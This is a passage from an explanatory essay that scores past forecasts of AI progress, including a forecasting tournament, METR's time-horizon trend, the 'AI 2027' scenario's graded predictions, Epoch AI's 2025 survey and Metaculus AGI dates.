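| MMLU score (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. These four surprises shouldn't count as separate failures, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong about all four.

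The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their record does not show a general tendency to underestimate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule does well on such questions, but it fails completely on the olympiad.

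The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. In one round, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but a system had already reached 33%, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panellists had raised their expectations when the Institute surveyed them again in April and May 2026.

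### Two forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, that length was 60 minutes.

A no-change forecast for February 2026 would have been 60 minutes. METR had published a doubling time of 207 days, based on models since 2019. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after 346 days, so the same-trend forecast for that date was

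60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes.

In early 2025, some people thought the pace had picked up in 2024 and used a doubling time of about four months instead.

| Forecast made from February 2025 | For February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Same level | 1 hour |
| Same trend, doubling every 207 days | about 3.2 hours |
| Same trend, doubling every four months | about 7 hours |
| Measured | about 12 hours |

The no-change forecast was too low by a factor of twelve and METR's long-run trend by a factor of nearly four. Even the faster trend was too slow. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives a much later forecast, made in mid-January, of how far the measure would get by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low.

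The 12-hour estimate is rough. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours, and lowered its recent estimates by up to 20% in March 2026 after finding a problem in its method. Taking 20% off the bottom of the range leaves 4.8 hours, which is still well above the long-run trend. METR had also changed its set of tasks in January 2026, but the new set's long-run doubling time of 196 days would have raised the forecast only to about 200 minutes.

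The direction of the error is fairly certain, but its size is unclear. People also sometimes read too much into the measure. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The "AI 2027" scenario contains many figures that readers could check, though it was not quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety, Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be. Its overall timing was close to what his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thought most likely when they began writing. Lifland himself expected AI to match the best programmers in about 2030, some three years later than in the scenario.

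*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual pace of AI progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. By this simple measure, progress was a third as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

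They found that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They averaged within each category first, which was a sensible way to keep computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, from dominating the result. Counting each prediction equally gives higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research did worst. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this is mostly because the authors later lowered their estimate for the starting point, early 2025. They did so after METR published a study, which came out after the scenario, suggesting that AI tools helped programmers less than the authors had thought.

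The grade has since gone up. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with 75% as a rough single figure. At 75%, an event the scenario places 12 months ahead takes 16 months. Some of the rise may come from a change in scoring, because they had dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified.

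They also list failed predictions that a figure for the pace of progress doesn't capture. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as they know, this has not happened. OpenAI and Anthropic are less secure than the scenario's leading company. Public concern about AI did not rise in the survey they had chosen, and they call this their biggest error.

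Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, though Alexander helped write "AI 2027" and so is not a neutral judge. Alexander lists three misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also overestimated the effect of AI propaganda.

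### Tests, useful work and arrival dates

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of forecasts for 2025, whose errors can be compared across different targets. Most of the 421 respondents worked in AI or followed it closely, and half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
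|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

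(The second figures in the first two rows are the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model, while the survey was still open.)

These optimists predicted test results quite well, and a no-change forecast would have done worse on all four tests. They underestimated revenue by nearly half. A no-change forecast of public concern would have been much more accurate than theirs. Revenue and public concern are single quantities, each measured over a single year, so these results can't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat money and public opinion as one thing called "impact".

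Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench Verified scores fell short, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. OpenAI's later audit suggests they may have been. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is

0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 16%

of the whole set, so a program that solved every problem properly could have scored as low as 84%. The forecasters' 88% and the 85% in "AI 2027" may have been too high partly because the test was broken.

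Forecasts have also overestimated AI's effect on useful work at least once. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and economists and AI researchers expected a reduction of nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with the tools. A forecast of no change would have been closer than any of these.

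A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR suspects the real figure is higher, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Over seven months, Anthropic's employees raised their estimate of the speed-up from 1.25 times to 4 times, though Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimate it. These estimates are so far apart that a forecast that AI would double a programmer's speed in 2026 could be too high or too low.

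Forecasts about mathematical research are also difficult to score because the outcome can be ambiguous. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer he had decided that the prediction was wrong, but on closer inspection he found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed.

Forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive have the longest record of failure. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "mostly false". The same review lists a 60% forecast that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36.

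The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, has done much better. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. His 2026 list opens with the prediction that nobody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work, in 2026 or 2027. A good record of predicting what will not happen in the next year or two is little guide to 2035.

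Crowd forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone have not always moved earlier as test scores rose. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" was in 2027 for much of 2025. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, gives it as February 2028, and by late July 2026 Metaculus's own list showed August 2028, although test scores had risen throughout. To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to pass a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. AI companies have little reason to aim for that combination, so the date may slip for reasons unrelated to how capable their systems are. On a more demanding Metaculus question, about the first general AI, the date moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032.

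The assumptions behind a forecast can prove wrong long before its date arrives. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated about an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. It is too early to score that forecast, but Scott Alexander checked its assumptions in a retrospective, which a commenter quotes in reply to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. She assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Compounded over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had said the efficiency estimate was the input she was least sure of.

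### What nobody can score yet

Some forecasts are not yet due. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A claimed solution would take time to confirm, because the institute that offers the prizes normally waits two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept it. People will probably also disagree about what counts as substantial help.

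METR's measure may stop being useful before the forecasts made with it come due. Extending the 207-day trend for a year from 12 hours gives about 41 hours for February 2027. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it needs harder tasks before anyone can check that forecast. Lifland and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

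Other questions depend on what people will say. In 2026 the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Institute once confused forecasts of the panel's opinion with forecasts of events. It asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The expected share can differ from the probability, since someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario gives it no chance of winning a majority. The Institute corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

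The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the two groups' Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which puts the superforecasters ahead by 0.008.
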